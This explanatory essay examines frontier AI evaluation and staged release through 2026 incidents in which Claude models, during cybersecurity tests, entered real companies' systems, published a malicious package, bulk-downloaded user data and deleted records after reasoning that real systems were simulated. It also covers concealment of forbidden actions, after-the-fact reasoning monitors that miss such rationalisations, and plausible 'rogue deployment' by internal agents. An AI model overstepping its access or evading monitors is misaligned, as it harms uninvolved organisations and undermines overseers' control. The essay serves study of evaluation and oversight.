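In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

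Anthropic's fuller assessment, published in September, covers four incidents. All happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs involved one model instance at a time and took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

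The incident involving Claude Mythos 5 concerned Anthropic most. The model published a malicious package in a public software repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, so it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped when it realised that the systems were real. But when Anthropic reran that transcript from different points, the model usually continued the attack.

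In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that two kinds of misalignment were also involved: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued their task recklessly. When Anthropic changed the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company found no attempt in any incident to hide evidence, coordinate with other models or pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

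Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models and does not consider them a new kind of failure, but it changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. A small flaw in one model can't be assumed to stay small in its successor. Mythos Preview had also acted recklessly at times, but Mythos 5's reckless actions reached real companies.

The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. They happened during Anthropic's regular pre-release tests, but the company did not find the first three until July, after Mythos 5 had come out. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and left out some from runs with internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer can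 therefore run a revealing test and learn nothing from it for months because nobody has checked what the model did.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests that resemble the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a separate replication of the Mythos 5 scenario, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

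Monitoring had better results. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. This weakness matters more after a jump, since a stronger model may produce more persuasive reasoning.

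Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and it has set stricter requirements for partners that test models without safeguards. But isolation is not possible for every test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. An evaluator that wants to know how a model behaves with real access has to accept some of this risk, but it can reduce the risk by starting offline and adding live monitoring before it opens any connection.

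### Time and internal deployment

METR's 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. Studies with human participants take longer, so Anthropic did its expert testing and trials for biological weapons risk on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. It used automated tests to check that the snapshot's relevant abilities were comparable to the final model's. That is a reasonable compromise when a model changes slowly, but a late gain from RL could make the older snapshot a poor substitute.

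While such tests are under way, a company has strong reasons to let its staff use the model. Some problems appear only in long, varied work that no test reproduces, so internal use is partly evaluation. The model can also help with research and coding, including work on its own successor. Most release decisions concern customers, so a company can use a model internally long before deciding whether to sell it.

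Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before allowing wide internal use, mainly to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff got access to an early version on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic published its evaluation on 7 April. The 24-hour review was better than none, but it was much shorter than a single METR evaluation.

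Internal use can be riskier than public use in some respects, because a model inside an AI company may work on training code, security systems or the monitors meant to catch it, whereas a customer's model usually works with the customer's files. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a review of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. This doesn't mean that any agent had tried, or that such a deployment would have lasted.

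The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that AI companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with far more compute. A jump can therefore have its first large effects inside the company that made the model, before customers or regulators know about it.

A company could wait until the main evaluations are finished. The AI Futures Project estimates that waiting 14 days before using each new system in research would set back automated research by about two weeks. That is a considerable delay for a company in a race, but it is also about the time METR needs to evaluate a model. A compromise with a shorter delay would be to let a small group use the model at first, without access to training code or security systems, while the slower tests continue.

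### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best available evidence that evaluation can still work after a jump in capability. Anthropic says the model brought a larger gain than most of its earlier releases, and that the gain was above the company's previous trend. Testing showed a particularly large gain in cybersecurity, where the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

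Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a model of similar strength. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that a company initially kept from the public altogether. In his view, the danger from GPT-2 had been vague, while a public release of Mythos Preview would have given attackers ways into almost all important software.

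The tests also revealed weaknesses that kept Anthropic from being more alarmed. Experts in biology found the model very good at combining published knowledge but weak at judging which new approaches were feasible. When biologists used it in a trial to plan catastrophic scenarios, every plan they produced had critical flaws. In everyday research, it made mistakes that a good researcher would not. For example, when asked to speed up a program, it ran about 160 further experiments, most with identical code, to try for a lucky measurement. Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, and that the model's gains had not come from AI doing the research.

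A warning during training led to an early review, testing found a specific danger, and the company limited access before that danger could spread. This is roughly what staged scaling is supposed to achieve, and it happened even though many older tests had become too easy.

But the outcome depended on Anthropic's willingness to give up revenue. The company notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold the model back, so different managers with the same test results could have released it without breaking the policy. The hacking ability was also fairly easy to recognise, because a browser exploit either works or doesn't. A gain in persuasion or in the ability to deceive evaluators would have been harder to confirm, which would have made holding the model back harder to defend.

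Near the end of the evaluation, Anthropic also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and overestimate how reliably it could monitor the model's reasoning. It had seen rare cases of models taking clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer cases in which they seemed to conceal them. It was not confident that it had found all problems of this kind, and warned that its methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems. The testing incidents with Mythos 5 a few months later suggest that the warning was justified.

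The Mythos Preview case is weaker evidence about a model several years ahead of the trend, because evaluators might be unable to judge such a model's work. On the public capabilities index, Anthropic's best model of June 2026 was only about four months ahead of the recent trend. Staff could still understand what Mythos Preview was doing when it failed, and could check its results.

### Access in stages

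After training, a developer can still release a model in stages, so that the number of people and systems exposed to its full capability grows gradually. Mythos Preview went through a short review before Anthropic's staff got access, followed by outside testers and partners. The public got access to a comparable model about two months after the April announcement. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners and sold the public Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards.

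The restrictions on Fable 5 were broad. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how a wide range of biology questions caused the system to switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and how customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Switching to an older model is useful when capabilities jump unevenly, because customers can use the gains in harmless subjects while the developer withholds those it isn't ready to release. But the switch can block too much, and Mowshowitz found the range of blocked questions sometimes comically wide. Anthropic also says the safeguards are imperfect.

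Staged access works best against misuse. Most people who would use a model to attack others are outside the company, so they get access last and face the most safeguards. Staged access works less well when the danger is the model itself, because the first users are the company's staff, who may give the model access to the systems it would need to avoid control. To reduce that danger, the early stages should limit what the model can reach as well as how many people can use it.

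Outside evaluators can make each stage more informative. METR has examined unreleased models at four companies, and its agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents gives it access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. Preparing for that investigation led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident. But METR has limited staff, and as of its last update in the spring, its public list of time horizons did not include Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Companies also decide how much of the evidence the public sees. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's review of Anthropic's research were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate after an algorithmic breakthrough, but outsiders may therefore learn least about the methods behind the largest jumps.

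Holding a model back doesn't undo the training. Someone can still steal the parameters. Staff know which methods worked, and some will move to competitors. If the company uses the model for research, its next model may benefit from the jump before the public has access to this one. Other developers also keep working, so a delay protects people only until one of them trains a similar model and releases it with fewer restrictions.

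Some harm can also happen before the first stage ends. The companies whose systems Claude models entered had not agreed to take part in a test, and limiting the later release could not undo the copying or deleting the models had done. Those losses were survivable. If a jump produced a model that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the first critical try would begin when staff or evaluators first ran it with enough access to cause one, perhaps weeks before any decision about release was due.
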